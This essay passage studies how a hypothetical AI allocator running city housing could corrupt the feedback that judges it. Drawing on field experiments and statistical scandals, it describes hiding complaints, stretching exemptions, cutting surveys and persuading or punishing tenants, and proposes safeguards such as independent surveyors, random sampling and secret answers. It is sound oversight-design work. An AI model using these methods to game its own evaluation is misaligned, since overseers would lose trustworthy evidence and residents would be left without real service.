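Suppose 1,000 customers contact a bank. The chatbot solves 600 problems, 150 customers give up and 250 reach an employee, so the deflection rate (the share of customers who never reach an employee) is 75%. The bank then moves the "speak to someone" button behind three more questions. The chatbot still solves 600 problems, but now 300 customers give up and 100 reach an employee. The deflection rate rises to 90% because 150 more customers leave without help.

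In *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described customers stuck in loops of unhelpful answers with no way to reach a person. It also warned that a chatbot may not recognise when a customer is disputing a transaction, even though a dispute can trigger the bank's legal duty to investigate. Complaints that a system doesn't recognise as complaints are left out of any count.

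The Bureau drew partly on customers' complaints, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is. A badly written script also doesn't show that an AI learned to obstruct people. But a company that keeps whichever script has the highest deflection rate may well end up with one that obstructs them. It could measure performance better by counting customers who give up as failures and checking whether they later telephone or write about the same problem.

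### Exempt days for absent nurses

Redesigning the channel can leave every form and meter in place. The best-documented example is an experiment in Rajasthan, India, because researchers tracked both the official records and what was actually happening. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an attempt to get government nurses to come to work at rural health centres. A survey in 2002–2003 had found these centres closed 56% of the time.

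Seva Mandir, a local charity, gave nurses at randomly chosen centres a machine that stamped the date and time, which they had to use three times a day on a register on the wall. The charity passed the results to the district health administration, which had announced penalties in February 2006. A nurse who was absent on more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for her recorded absences, and she would be suspended after a second such month.

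Separately, field officers made unannounced visits to see whether nurses were there. At centres with a single nurse, which the charity monitored on Mondays, they found:

| Period | Monitored nurses present | Comparison nurses present |
|---|---|---|
| May–October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006–June 2007 | 43% | 43% |
| July 2007, approximately | 25% | 35% |

Monitoring seems to have nearly doubled attendance at first, then stopped working. The exact size of the early effect is uncertain. The paper calls the gap of about 28 points significant at the 5% level, but with a standard error of 14.8 points it falls slightly short. Visits to the comparison centres also began only in September 2006. The early gap across all days of the week is stronger evidence, at 24 points with a standard error of 9. At centres with two nurses, the charity monitored the second nurse three days a week. Her attendance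 on those days also fell, from over 60% in May 2006 to about 30% in July 2007.

As the second nurses' attendance fell, the official register filled up with "exempt days", which counted as attendance, and "machine problems", while recorded absences didn't rise. Some of the machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall, and nurses told the charity that they would do that.

The example of a nurse monitored on 12 days a month shows why exemptions were so effective. If she comes on 4 days and misses the other 8, she has missed two-thirds and loses pay. If 4 of the missed days become exempt, she is counted absent on only 4 days out of 12 and keeps her full salary, although her patients still find the door locked on 8 days.

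Nurses needed their supervisors to accept each exemption, and the district's chief medical officer received graphs of the increase. Banerjee and colleagues found that official meetings, which anyone could verify, had not become more frequent. The new exemptions were mostly for work in the field, such as surveys and immunisation, where nobody could check whether the nurse had gone. When the researchers asked for the administration's own list of exempt days, the health centres kept none and the officials above them wouldn't share theirs.

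They suggest that health officials couldn't easily refuse a scheme that came from the head of the district, but faced pressure from nurses to end it. Allowing exemptions let the officials keep the scheme on paper. Since everyone had followed the rules, the head of the district had no grounds to discipline anybody.

Patients didn't object either. Even while staff attendance was high, no more patients came to the centres, perhaps because they had given up on public health care or didn't want what it offered. People who have stopped using a service won't notice when its feedback channel fails, so a designer can't always rely on the public to detect the failure.

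This was one district with a few dozen monitored centres, and the people who weakened the scheme were under pressure from angry nurses. An allocator might feel no such pressure, but it would have the same opportunity to weaken its monitoring if it both did the work and ruled on exemptions. The experiment also suggests that when performance seems steady while excused cases grow, especially those with reasons nobody can verify, the excuses may be hiding a decline.

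### Argentina's official inflation, 2007 to 2015

Argentina's government went further and took over INDEC, the statistics office that produced the inflation figures. Inflation had become a political problem by 2006. According to a chart in *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021), the government first tried to identify the shops that INDEC sampled. An official who knows which shops are sampled can pressure only those shops. In January 2007, the government took direct control of INDEC and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index.

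Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, checked the result with software that recorded supermarket prices from the web every day between October 2007 and March 2011. He combined the prices into an index using the official weights and compared it with official figures for the same kinds of goods in Argentina and four other countries.

| Country | Online inflation, yearly average | Official inflation, yearly average |
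|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Venezuela | 27.4% | 29.4% |
| Argentina | 20.1% | 8.4% |

In Colombia and Brazil, online prices also matched the official index closely on average. In Argentina, online prices more than doubled over the whole period, while the official index rose by 35%. A second supermarket, a set of goods under price controls and a fixed basket of basic foods all showed the same kind of gap. The method covered only food, drink and household goods, which make up about half of Argentina's index, and relied mainly on one retailer. But the same limits did not produce a comparable gap in the other countries.

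The official inflation figure rose and fell at roughly the same times as online inflation, and Cavallo could reproduce it closely by taking a third of the online rate. He infers that somebody probably changed the final totals, which only a handful of people saw, rather than thousands of individual prices. His study doesn't confirm this, but if he is right, inspectors who check how staff collect prices could find nothing wrong.

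Other figures were inconsistent with the official price index. The index barely moved when farmers blocked roads in March 2008 and food prices jumped. The government let another price measure, the GDP deflator, rise faster, and Cavallo notes that the media and public rarely follow it. In both 2011 and 2012, the government raised the minimum wage by about 25%, which made sense only if inflation was far above the official figure. An inspector could look for similar contradictions between an allocator's reports and its plans, such as an order of plaster for three times as many flats as it estimates are damp.

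The false figure also distorted other statistics. Official poverty was 9.9% in early 2011, but Cavallo's adjusted estimate was 25.9%, because the official poverty line rose only as fast as the official price of food.

The government also suppressed competing numbers. In February 2011, it threatened fines and jail for economists who published their own estimates. Seven provinces announced they would stop publishing theirs. *The Billion Prices Project* (Cavallo and Rigobon, 2016) points out that online prices were especially useful at this stage because researchers could collect them from outside the country. It dates the end of the manipulation to December 2015, when a new government took office.

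### Recent disputes over official statistics

Most disputes over official figures are less clear, because the government has a reasonable explanation. Argentina's price index, for example, still uses spending patterns from 2004, and a version with patterns from 2017–2018 was due in February 2026. MercoPress' *Argentina’s stats chief quits as Milei’s government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026) reports that the head of INDEC resigned days before the planned launch and that the government postponed it indefinitely.

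The new version would give more weight to services, and the prices of electricity, gas, water and transport had been rising faster than those of many goods. In a hypothetical economy where goods prices rise by 20% and services prices by 50%, increasing the weight of services from 30% to 45% raises measured inflation from 29% to 33.5%.

The economy minister, Luis Caputo, said that the change would make practically no difference. According to Swissinfo's *Chefe do instituto que mede a inflação na Argentina renuncia*, he said the government expected inflation to fall and didn't want people to attribute the fall to a new index. El País's *Renuncia el jefe de estadísticas de Argentina por las trabas de Milei* (2026) calls this hard to believe and says everything pointed to a higher figure under the new method. A higher figure would have embarrassed the government, whose budget assumed 10.1% inflation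 for the year when private forecasts were around 20%.

Either explanation could account for a delay. But the government could have addressed its concern by publishing the old and new indexes side by side, which would also have shown who was right. By August, INDEC's staff were protesting that the update had been blocked for 184 days, according to El Ancasti's *Trabajadores del INDEC cuestionan al Gobierno por frenar el nuevo cálculo*. In late September, according to Ámbito's *INDEC*, a government spokesman agreed that the method needed updating but ruled out a change because an election year was near. An evaluator should look more closely when the reason given for a decision changes but the decision doesn't, although both reasons may be sincere.

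A measure that was fair when officials designed it can, as the world changes, start to make results look better than they are. Nobody in this dispute has to falsify a price, because whoever benefits can just leave the measure unchanged. An allocator could do the same by keeping a survey that has questions about coal stoves but none about damp.

In August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau reported weak job growth and lowered its estimates for the previous two months by a total of 258,000 jobs. Trump said the figures had been rigged to make him look bad, but offered no evidence. Critics, including William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, replied that the head of the bureau doesn't produce the estimates and that revisions are normal because some employers respond late. Large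 revisions are a fair reason to examine a survey's methods, but dismissing the bureau's head doesn't make employers respond sooner, and it shows her successor that reporting unwelcome numbers may lead to dismissal.

The next month, the US Department of Agriculture ended its annual food security report, which had tracked for about three decades how many households struggled to afford enough food. The department called the report redundant, costly and politicised. Critics answered that no other source measured hunger as thoroughly, and that the decision came soon after Congress had cut food assistance, when the report would have shown whether hunger rose. Cost is a legitimate reason to end a survey. The claim of redundancy is easier to test, because the department can name another survey and show that it answers the same questions for the same households.

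### Many small decisions, each defensible

A government that fires a statistician makes headlines. An allocator with enough responsibilities could get a similar result through routine administration. Suppose the city also lets it run tenant communications, check identities and manage the statistics budget, because one system can do all of this cheaply. In one year it makes four changes to complaints, each with a sensible reason:

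- It asks for proof of identity, to prevent fraud, and 15% of complainants don't get through.
- It moves complaints to an app, to save money, and 20% of the rest drop out.
- It closes cases after two weeks without a reply, to clear the backlog, which removes 25% of those left.
- It files condensation separately from damp, for technical accuracy, and another 20% leave the count.

Out of every 1,000 complaints that would have counted before, 408 remain, a fall of 59%. Each of the four changes removed no more than a quarter of the complaints left at that stage, so an official who reviewed the changes one at a time might approve them all.

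Cutting the statistics budget is even harder to notice. If the city surveys 4,000 of its 40,000 households, it can expect to hear from about 30 of the 300 in the damp block. If it surveys only 400, it can expect to hear from about 3, too few to tell a bad building from a few unhappy tenants. The smaller survey still represents the city as a whole, and the average may not change at all.

Leaving people out does move the average. Suppose 4,000 tenants in damp flats rate their homes 3 out of 10 and the other 36,000 rate theirs 7, for an average of 6.6. The allocator stops surveying flats "awaiting major works", on the grounds that their tenants will soon have better conditions. The average rises to 7 and will stay there until the works start.

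The allocator can do all of this without breaking a rule or stating anything false. Most decisions have dozens of defensible options, and an allocator that picks the one with the best predicted score will tend to pick options that reduce bad news. Checking whether each decision was reasonable can't catch this, because all the options were reasonable.

A reviewer can look at the decisions together rather than one at a time. If administrative changes had nothing to do with the score, some would raise complaints and others would lower them. The chance that ten changes would all lower complaints would be about the same as that of a fair coin landing heads ten times in a row, or 1 in 1,024. This overstates the evidence, because one cause unrelated to the score, such as a budget cut, can push many changes in the same direction. The reviewer should also ask which alternatives the allocator considered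 and how it predicted each would affect the score.

Independent auditors can help, but only if the allocator doesn't control their access or their pay. The city should also record the channel's settings before the allocator starts work, so that it can compare later settings with them.

### Control points and the signs that they have moved

Each of these signs can have an innocent cause, so it justifies an investigation but doesn't prove tampering.

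| Control point | Sign that the allocator has moved it |
|---|---|
| Who can complain | More people fail identity checks, and they come mostly from groups with poor service |
| How much effort it takes | More people start a complaint without finishing it, and no repair decision uses the extra questions |
| Who answers | Fewer people reach a human, while more try again by another route |
| What happens to complainants | Inspections, lost benefits or evictions are more common after a complaint than among similar people who didn't complain |
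| When a case closes | More cases close because nobody replied |
| Which cases are exempt | Excused cases grow while recorded failures stay flat, and the excuses are hard to verify |
| How complaints are sorted | Counted categories shrink while uncounted ones grow by a similar amount |
| Who is in the survey | The score rises overall but not among people who were eligible under both the old and new rules |
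| What the survey asks, and when | Ratings jump at the first survey with new wording or a new date |
| How answers become a score | Last year's answers score better under this year's rule, or an outdated rule survives because its replacement would score worse |
| Who does the counting | Staff leave or lose their jobs after bad results, without any finding of error |
| What the city pays to measure | Cuts fall on the surveys that show the worst results, and nothing replaces them |
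| What the public can see | Headline figures continue, but raw counts, definitions or competing estimates disappear |
| Which figures guide the work | The allocator's orders and forecasts assume worse conditions than it reports |

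## Choosing who collects the feedback, and from whom

An allocator can move those control points only if someone has given it access. Before the allocator starts work, a designer can deny it access to several of them by deciding who appoints and pays the people who collect the feedback, whom they ask, whether the answers are secret, and whether anyone can gain or lose by what they say. The best evidence on these decisions comes from field studies of human institutions, including three large randomised experiments.

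### Who appoints and pays the collector

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a certificate, could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and risked losing the certificate if they filed a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) infer in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors often skipped some measurements.

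Researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. Half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the colleges'.

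The clearest sign of false reporting was the number of readings that fell just below the legal limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, the shares between 75% and 100% of the limit were:

| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Factories with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the factory wasn't their customer, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

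Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water and mostly at the dirtiest sites. This figure is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few extremely polluted factories in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of these factories, so a city that ignores its survey wouldn't get the same result by making the survey honest.

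The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that each part depends on the others. Without re-checks, for example, a factory could still bribe its assigned auditor. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonus for accuracy began a year later, which suggests that the bonus helped too.

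A city can copy most of this. It can choose a survey firm by lot, pay it from a fund that the allocator doesn't manage, and have a second firm contact some of the same tenants again. If the second firm re-checks one interview in five, an interviewer who invents ten interviews has about an 11% chance of escaping notice, and one who invents twenty has about a 1% chance. Re-checking an opinion proves less than re-checking a chimney, though, because it can show that the interviewer wrote down what the tenant said but not that the tenant was right.

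Appointing and paying feedback collectors independently of the allocator mainly prevents it from redesigning the feedback channel, because it no longer controls the staff or the counting. This also stops collectors from suppressing bad answers to please the allocator. The allocator can still persuade or placate tenants, or punish those who complain.

It is also harder to keep a survey firm independent of an allocator than of a factory, since the firm may depend on the allocator for its offices and its employees' homes. The city could hire a firm from a place the allocator doesn't serve and fix the firm's budget several years ahead. If the firm uses AI to conduct interviews, the AI shouldn't be another copy of the allocator.

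### Complaints or a random sample

Complaints come from a self-selected group, and very few people with a grievance complain. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of India's subsidised food scheme, which serves hundreds of millions of people. About 32% of the food never reaches them, yet the authorities registered only 8,292 complaints about it between 2012 and 2016.

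The alternative is to pick people at random and ask them. In 2018, Telangana gave its 5.7 million landholding farmers about $0.9 billion in cheques, which local agricultural officers handed out at village meetings. Researchers picked 122 of the 498 officers at random, and the state's commissioner of agriculture told them that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers to ask whether the cheques had arrived, when, and whether anyone had demanded a bribe. The officers and their superiors would then see the results. The other officers heard nothing about the calls.

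Muralidharan and colleagues measured the effect with bank records of who had cashed a cheque, so their result doesn't depend on what farmers said by phone. Where officers expected calls, the share of farmers paid before the monsoon, when they needed the money for seed and labour, rose by 2.4 percentage points. The share ever paid rose by 1.3 points from 83%, so the number left unpaid fell by 7.8%. The calls cost 3.6 cents for each extra dollar that reached a farmer.

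Nearly all the improvement came before the officers received their results. They worked harder because they expected someone to ask about their work, though the state attached no bonus or penalty to the answers. An allocator has no reputation to protect, so it would respond only if the answers affected its score or its operators' decisions.

Random sampling makes placation much more expensive. The allocator can no longer pay off only the households that complain, because the survey firm may call any of their neighbours. Sampling also keeps the allocator from suppressing feedback with long forms and slow replies, since tenants don't have to start the process themselves.

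All this depends on the allocator not knowing whom the firm will call. If the firm surveys 4,000 of the city's 40,000 households and the list leaks, the allocator can get excellent ratings by serving only those households. The firm should therefore draw the names itself, as late as possible, and store them on systems that the allocator doesn't run.

The list it draws the names from matters just as much. Telangana's call centre could telephone only the 61% of farmers who had a number on the land register. Among farmers whose officers weren't expecting calls, 90% of those with a number eventually got their money, compared with 72% of those without one. So even a random sample of the telephone list would have made the programme look better than it was. The officers didn't seem to exploit this, as farmers without a listed number gained about as much from the monitoring as the others. But an allocator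 that holds the register could identify the people callers can't reach and move its effort away from them.

Some people on the list won't answer. The call centre completed interviews with 48% of the farmers it tried, and about 93% of those it asked were satisfied with the programme. The true share could be anywhere from 44%, if every farmer it missed was dissatisfied, to 97%, if they were all satisfied. It is probably nearer the top of that range, but readers can't judge that if a city publishes only the 93%. The city should also publish the response rate, and send interviewers to the homes of some of those who didn't reply.

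Factual questions were also more useful than questions about satisfaction. Reported satisfaction didn't measurably change in the monitored areas, although more farmers were getting their money. Satisfaction was already high, and the telephone sample was too small to detect a modest improvement. Farmers' answers about whether they had cashed a cheque matched the bank's records in 89% of cases. Muralidharan and colleagues consider this accurate enough to identify officers who need prompting, but not to justify serious action against them without several rounds of results.

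A random sample is a poor way to find a particular fault. If one flat has a gas leak, a survey of one household in ten will miss it nine times out of ten, but the tenant who smells gas will call the city's complaint line. The city can keep that line for finding faults and use the random sample to judge how well the allocator is doing.

### Why telephone calls worked and village meetings didn't

In an experiment in Indonesia, the public's feedback achieved little, which seems to contradict the experiment in Telangana. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. Some village officials stole part of the money, for example by billing for materials that never arrived or for work that villagers had done unpaid.

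Olken randomly chose some villages to hear that government auditors would definitely inspect their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. In a separate random draw, he chose villages where researchers would hand out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money. In some of these villages, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form. Villagers dropped the forms into sealed boxes, and a researcher read out a summary at the meeting.

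To find out how much money was missing, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also built four short roads to learn how much material disappears without any theft. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

Making an audit certain reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. The invitations raised attendance by about 40% and the forms produced hundreds of comments in each village, but neither had a statistically detectable effect on overall missing spending.

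The details help explain the difference from Telangana. The invitations reduced theft from wages but had no effect on theft from materials, which made up about three-quarters of the spending. A worker knows what he earned and wants any pay that was withheld, but nobody in the village knows how much gravel lies under the road, and anyone who takes the trouble to find out does so for everybody else's benefit. The farmers in Telangana were in the same position as the workers, because each was asked about money the state owed her. They also answered in private, in about four minutes, without having to challenge an official at a meeting.

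The comment forms did reduce missing spending in villages where only schools distributed them. In the other villages, neighbourhood heads handed them out, and village elites could pass them disproportionately to their supporters. The questions, sealed boxes and promise of anonymity were the same in both groups. An otherwise independent survey could lose most of its value in the same way if its designer lets the allocator send it out.

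Audits also had weaknesses. Almost 20% of spending was still missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found evidence that would prove theft. Officials in those villages also gave more of the paid jobs to their relatives, perhaps because this was harder to punish. An allocator under inspection could similarly move its tampering to whatever the inspectors don't examine.

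Inspection may also discourage the public from monitoring. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, re-analysed Olken's experiment and found that the invitations and forms had a large effect in villages that weren't expecting an audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages that were. The comparison is fair because Olken assigned audits and invitations independently, but the finding comes from a later re-analysis and should be tested again. If it holds, the average effect that Olken reported hid this difference. It would also mean that a city can't simply add the benefits of inspectors to those of public feedback, since people may stop watching once they think an expert is doing it for them.

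In Gujarat, Telangana and Java, officials or auditors behaved better when someone they didn't control was going to check a fact. The experiments give much less support to the idea that more public participation alone is enough.

### A large survey or a small panel

Some questions are too complicated for a four-minute telephone call. Tenants can say whether their heating works, but few could say offhand whether the allocator is putting enough into the pension fund. A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who spend several days hearing evidence and debating it before reaching a judgement. Panel members could question an actuary, ask for missing figures and compare options that no survey had offered.

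In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose giving public deliberation a central role in steering governments, companies and powerful AI. They define people's will as the preferences they hold after deliberation, so a panel that deliberates measures it more closely than a quick poll does. They describe their proposals as sketches or hypotheses, and they argue for the value of deliberation without focusing on how well it would resist tampering by the system it judges.

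A panel is easier to influence than a survey because it includes fewer people. To move a result by 12 percentage points, the allocator would have to change the minds of 6 people on a panel of 50, but 480 people in a survey of 4,000. With only 6 people to persuade, it could study each of them closely. Chance also affects a small group more. Even if nobody interferes, the share of a 50-person panel holding some view will often differ from the city's share by 10 points or more, while a well-run survey of 4,000 will usually be within about 1.5 points.

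The panel's greatest advantage is that its members learn, but this is also a risk because they learn from whatever material they receive. If the allocator writes the briefing, they will spend several days reading its case. Konya and colleagues hope that AI can improve deliberation by tailoring the experience to each participant and by condensing what participants say. Both could be useful, but it would be dangerous to give either job to the AI whose work the panel is judging. It could choose the argument most likely to persuade each member, then decide how to summarise the discussion.

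The city can reduce these risks by keeping members' names from the allocator, letting the allocator's critics write part of the briefing, and ending with a secret vote. It can also run several panels at once with different briefings. If a panel that read only the allocator's material judges the allocator far more favourably than the others do, the material probably caused the difference, although small panels can also disagree by chance.

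A panel protects better than a survey against persuasion that depends on people not knowing the facts, because its members have time to check them. Panel members are also harder to placate with visible favours, since they can ask what the city went without to pay for them. But the allocator has fewer people to bribe or threaten, and whoever sets the panel's agenda can redesign the feedback channel by leaving a subject out.

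### Secret answers

A tenant who depends on the allocator may not tell the truth if she thinks it will find out what she said. The best evidence on this comes from the history of the secret ballot, and *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) examines an unusually clear change to secret voting.

Before 1958, each political party in Chile printed its own ballot papers. To vote for the Socialists, a farm worker had to ask for a Socialist ballot, so it was fairly easy to find out how he had voted. Many estates relied on *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on the landlord's property. Landlords registered them to vote, taught them to sign their names so that they would count as literate, and went with them to the polls. Their conditions were better than a migrant labourer's, so expulsion was a serious threat.

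In Baland and Robinson's model of this relationship, a worker's place on the estate is worth *R* more to him than his best alternative, and voting for his own party is worth *s*. If *R* is greater than *s*, the landlord can control his vote and sell it to another party at a profit. A worker is therefore easier to control when he has more to lose by being dismissed. For a tenant who gets her home, food and medicine from one allocator, *R* includes almost everything she has.

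In May 1958, Chile introduced a single official ballot paper that listed every party. Baland and Robinson compared voting in 246 municipalities in the parliamentary elections before and after the reform. Between 1957 and 1965, the right-wing parties that landlords favoured lost 30.3 percentage points of the vote in municipalities with more *inquilinos* than the median, and 16.2 points in those with fewer. In the province of Colchagua, their share fell from 70.2% to 22.5%.

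The right was declining everywhere, partly because the Christian Democrats were becoming more popular, so the 14.1-point difference between the two groups of municipalities is a better estimate of the effect than either fall alone. It could still be too high if the Christian Democrats appealed especially to estate workers for reasons unrelated to the reform. Land prices provide some independent support. *Land and Politics*, a follow-up study, found that the reform lowered them by about 26% in areas where most workers had this kind of tie to a landlord, which makes sense if buyers had been paying partly for the votes that came with the land.

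If answers are kept secret from the allocator, it can't punish people for them or pay a tenant for a good rating. This prevents one form of suppression and one kind of placation. Secrecy doesn't prevent persuasion, and a survey with secret answers can still use a badly chosen sample or misleading questions.

Removing names isn't enough to make answers secret. In France before 1913, officials could often tell how someone had voted from the thickness, colour or size of the ballot paper. In an online survey, the time of the reply, the device and the wording of any comments can identify the respondent in the same way. If the city publishes ratings for each staircase, and all eight households on one of them give the lowest mark, the ratings also reveal every household's answer to the allocator. The survey firm should combine small groups before it publishes anything.

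Secrecy should also be compulsory. If tenants can prove what they answered, the allocator can offer a rent credit to anyone who shows a high rating, and a tenant who declines to show hers reveals that it was low. Polling booths prevent this for votes, but people who complete a survey at home on their phones can take a screenshot of their answers.

The survey firm still needs to know who answered so it can re-check interviews, as the colleges in Gujarat re-checked readings. A repair crew also needs to know whose boiler to fix. A workable compromise is to let tenants report faults under their own names and rate the allocator in a separate survey, where the firm never shares individual answers.

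### A dial in every living room

Fifteen years after Chile adopted the official ballot, the country came close to trying a different way of collecting opinion. Stafford Beer, a British expert in management and cybernetics (the study of control and communication), was helping Salvador Allende's government build a computer-assisted system for managing state-owned industry. He also planned "algedonic meters", named after the Greek words for pain and pleasure. People would turn a simple dial at home to show how satisfied they were. During a political broadcast, for example, a display in the studio could show the combined reading to both the speaker and the public. The project produced prototypes, but a military coup ended Allende's government in September 1973, before the meters came into general use.

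A dial is attractive because it could register a cold flat in January that same evening, while a city relying on a quarterly survey would not find out until April. A dial also has no wording for officials to manipulate and no form for them to lengthen.

The main objection is surveillance. A device that sends a reading from every home could reveal which home sent it, even if the government wants only the total. Such a device would undo much of what the secret ballot achieved. A promise of anonymity also depends on whoever controls the equipment later. The regime that took power in 1973 imprisoned, tortured and killed political opponents, and it could have used a record of which households had turned their dials towards Allende. Hardware that adds up a whole neighbourhood's readings before anyone can see them would be safer than a rule against looking at individual readings.

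The speed of the meters would also be a danger with an allocator. If the readings change while it is speaking, it can learn which sentence raised satisfaction and use more like it in the next broadcast. A repair takes weeks to affect the readings, so trial and error would improve the allocator's speeches much faster than its repairs. The meters also don't record reasons, so nobody could tell from the total whether people were responding to warmer flats or to a better speech. The city could still use the meters to alert its inspectors, as long as the allocator doesn't see the readings as they arrive.

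### Paying people to be honest

Tenants with nothing to fear may still answer carelessly or say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. The Gujarat experiment dealt with the equivalent problem by paying auditors according to how closely their readings matched a second measurement, but no second measurement exists for an opinion.

In 2004, the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a way round this called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer it. The scheme rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

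score for an answer = log(actual share who gave it ÷ share that people predicted)

The predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. People also earn points for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

It works because people use their own experience as evidence about others. Suppose a city is equally likely to have 20% or 60% of its flats cold, and no tenant knows which. A tenant in a cold flat has some reason to think that the worse case is true. If she reasons correctly, she will predict that 50% of tenants have cold flats, while a tenant in a warm flat will predict 33%. She therefore expects the others to underestimate how common her answer is, and so does he. If everyone else answers honestly, their expected scores (using natural logarithms) are:

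| Tenant's real situation | Expected score for "cold" | Expected score for "warm" |
|---|---|---|
| Cold flat | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Warm flat | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both tenants expect to do best by telling the truth, although nobody has inspected either flat.

The scheme needs many respondents who start with similar beliefs about the city and expect one another to be honest. Few tenants will work out the logarithms, so most would have to trust the city when it says that honest answers earn more. The firm has to link each payment to a person, which creates a record that would be useful to the allocator. And a payment of a few pounds won't outweigh a tenant's fear of losing her home, so the scheme can supplement secrecy but not replace it.

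The allocator could also weaken the incentive without changing the survey. If it announced that exactly 5% of flats are cold, and everyone believed it, a tenant could learn nothing about other flats from her own. She would expect a score of zero whichever answer she gave, so the scheme would no longer give her any reason to be honest.

The scheme fails more thoroughly against persuasion, because it rewards people for reporting what they believe, wherever the belief came from. If the allocator has convinced a tenant that 16 degrees is warm, "warm" is her honest answer, and the city will pay her for giving it. A scheme that rewards honesty therefore helps against careless or flattering answers, and perhaps against mild pressure, but it can't detect when the allocator has produced a sincere belief.

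### What independence can't protect

Suppose the city adopts all of these protections. It hires a survey firm from elsewhere, pays it from a protected fund, picks tenants by lot, keeps their answers secret and rewards honesty. Meanwhile, the allocator runs the open campaign for cooler homes described earlier, and most tenants start telling the firm that they are satisfied. The second firm calls some of them back and gets the same answer. The ratings have risen although the flats are as cold as before, and nobody has lied, leaked a name or altered a number.

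In the three field experiments, researchers could compare what people reported with physical evidence or records that no official could change by persuasion, such as dust in a chimney, a bank's record of a cashed cheque or the gravel under a road. Chile's elections had no equivalent, because nobody can directly measure a voter's true preference. The official ballot let workers vote against their landlord, but he could still try to persuade them, as could every party and priest in the district.

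People accept that kind of influence in politics partly because many others compete to exert it and none can talk to everyone. An allocator that serves the whole city could talk privately with every household each week, and current AI systems can already change opinions in a single conversation. An independent survey firm would accurately record the changed opinions, so the city would have to measure the temperature in the flats to learn that they were cold.

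## Choosing how much the feedback counts, and when

Once the city has thermometers in the flats, the temperature readings may disagree with what tenants say about the temperature. The city has to decide how much each counts towards the allocator's score, and whether to ask for people's judgement before the allocator acts, straight afterwards, or once the winter is over. These decisions can remove some of the allocator's reasons to tamper, whereas secrecy and independent staff only make tampering harder.

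### Counting the survey for less

The simplest change is to give the survey less weight. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study decisions based on data that people manipulate because they know how the decisions work. In their framework, the data become less informative as decisions depend more on them. They conclude that a decision-maker should commit to using such data less than would otherwise seem best.

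An invented example shows why this takes a commitment. Suppose each district has its own housing allocator, and the city divides money among them according to its estimate of their quality, which is *w* times their rating. The more the rating counts, the more each allocator inflates it:

rating = quality + w × skill at influence

The city can't just subtract the average inflation, because some allocators are better at influence than others. If quality and skill at influence are unrelated, and each is measured from its average and has a variance of 1, the city's average squared error is (1 − w)² + w⁴.

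| Weight on ratings (w) | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

If the city gives the ratings full weight, allocators inflate them so much that the city would do just as well to ignore them. The best weight is 0.59. But when allocators expect that weight, they inflate their ratings so little that a statistician would recommend 0.74 from the results. If the city agreed, allocators would inflate more the next year, the statistician would revise the advice, and the weight would eventually settle at 0.68, where the error is larger than at 0.59. To do better, the city has to fix the weight in advance and keep it even when the ratings look trustworthy.

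If a firm halves a worker's bonus, she may stop chasing it and go back to doing the job properly, but an AI allocator that simply maximises its score won't change its behaviour if the city halves every number in that score. Reducing the weight on the survey therefore helps only if the city gives that weight to something else.

In the budget example, the allocator divides 100 units between services, x, and influence, y. Suppose the city puts a weight of λ on an outcome measure that influence can't move, and the rest on the survey. Services raise both measures, but influence raises only the survey:

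score = 4√x + (1 − λ)k√y

When influence is cheap, at k = 8, the results are:

| λ | Services (x) | Influence (y) | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 89.4 | 17.9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 56.6 | 28.3 |
| 0.9 | 96.2 | 3.8 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

At λ = 0.9, tenants get nearly all of the 40 units of welfare that an honest allocator would deliver. Welfare would fall back to 17.9 only if influence became ten times as effective, at k = 80. The change more than doubles welfare but cuts the score by more than half, so an official who compared scores before and after would think the change had failed.

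### When the outcome measure misses something

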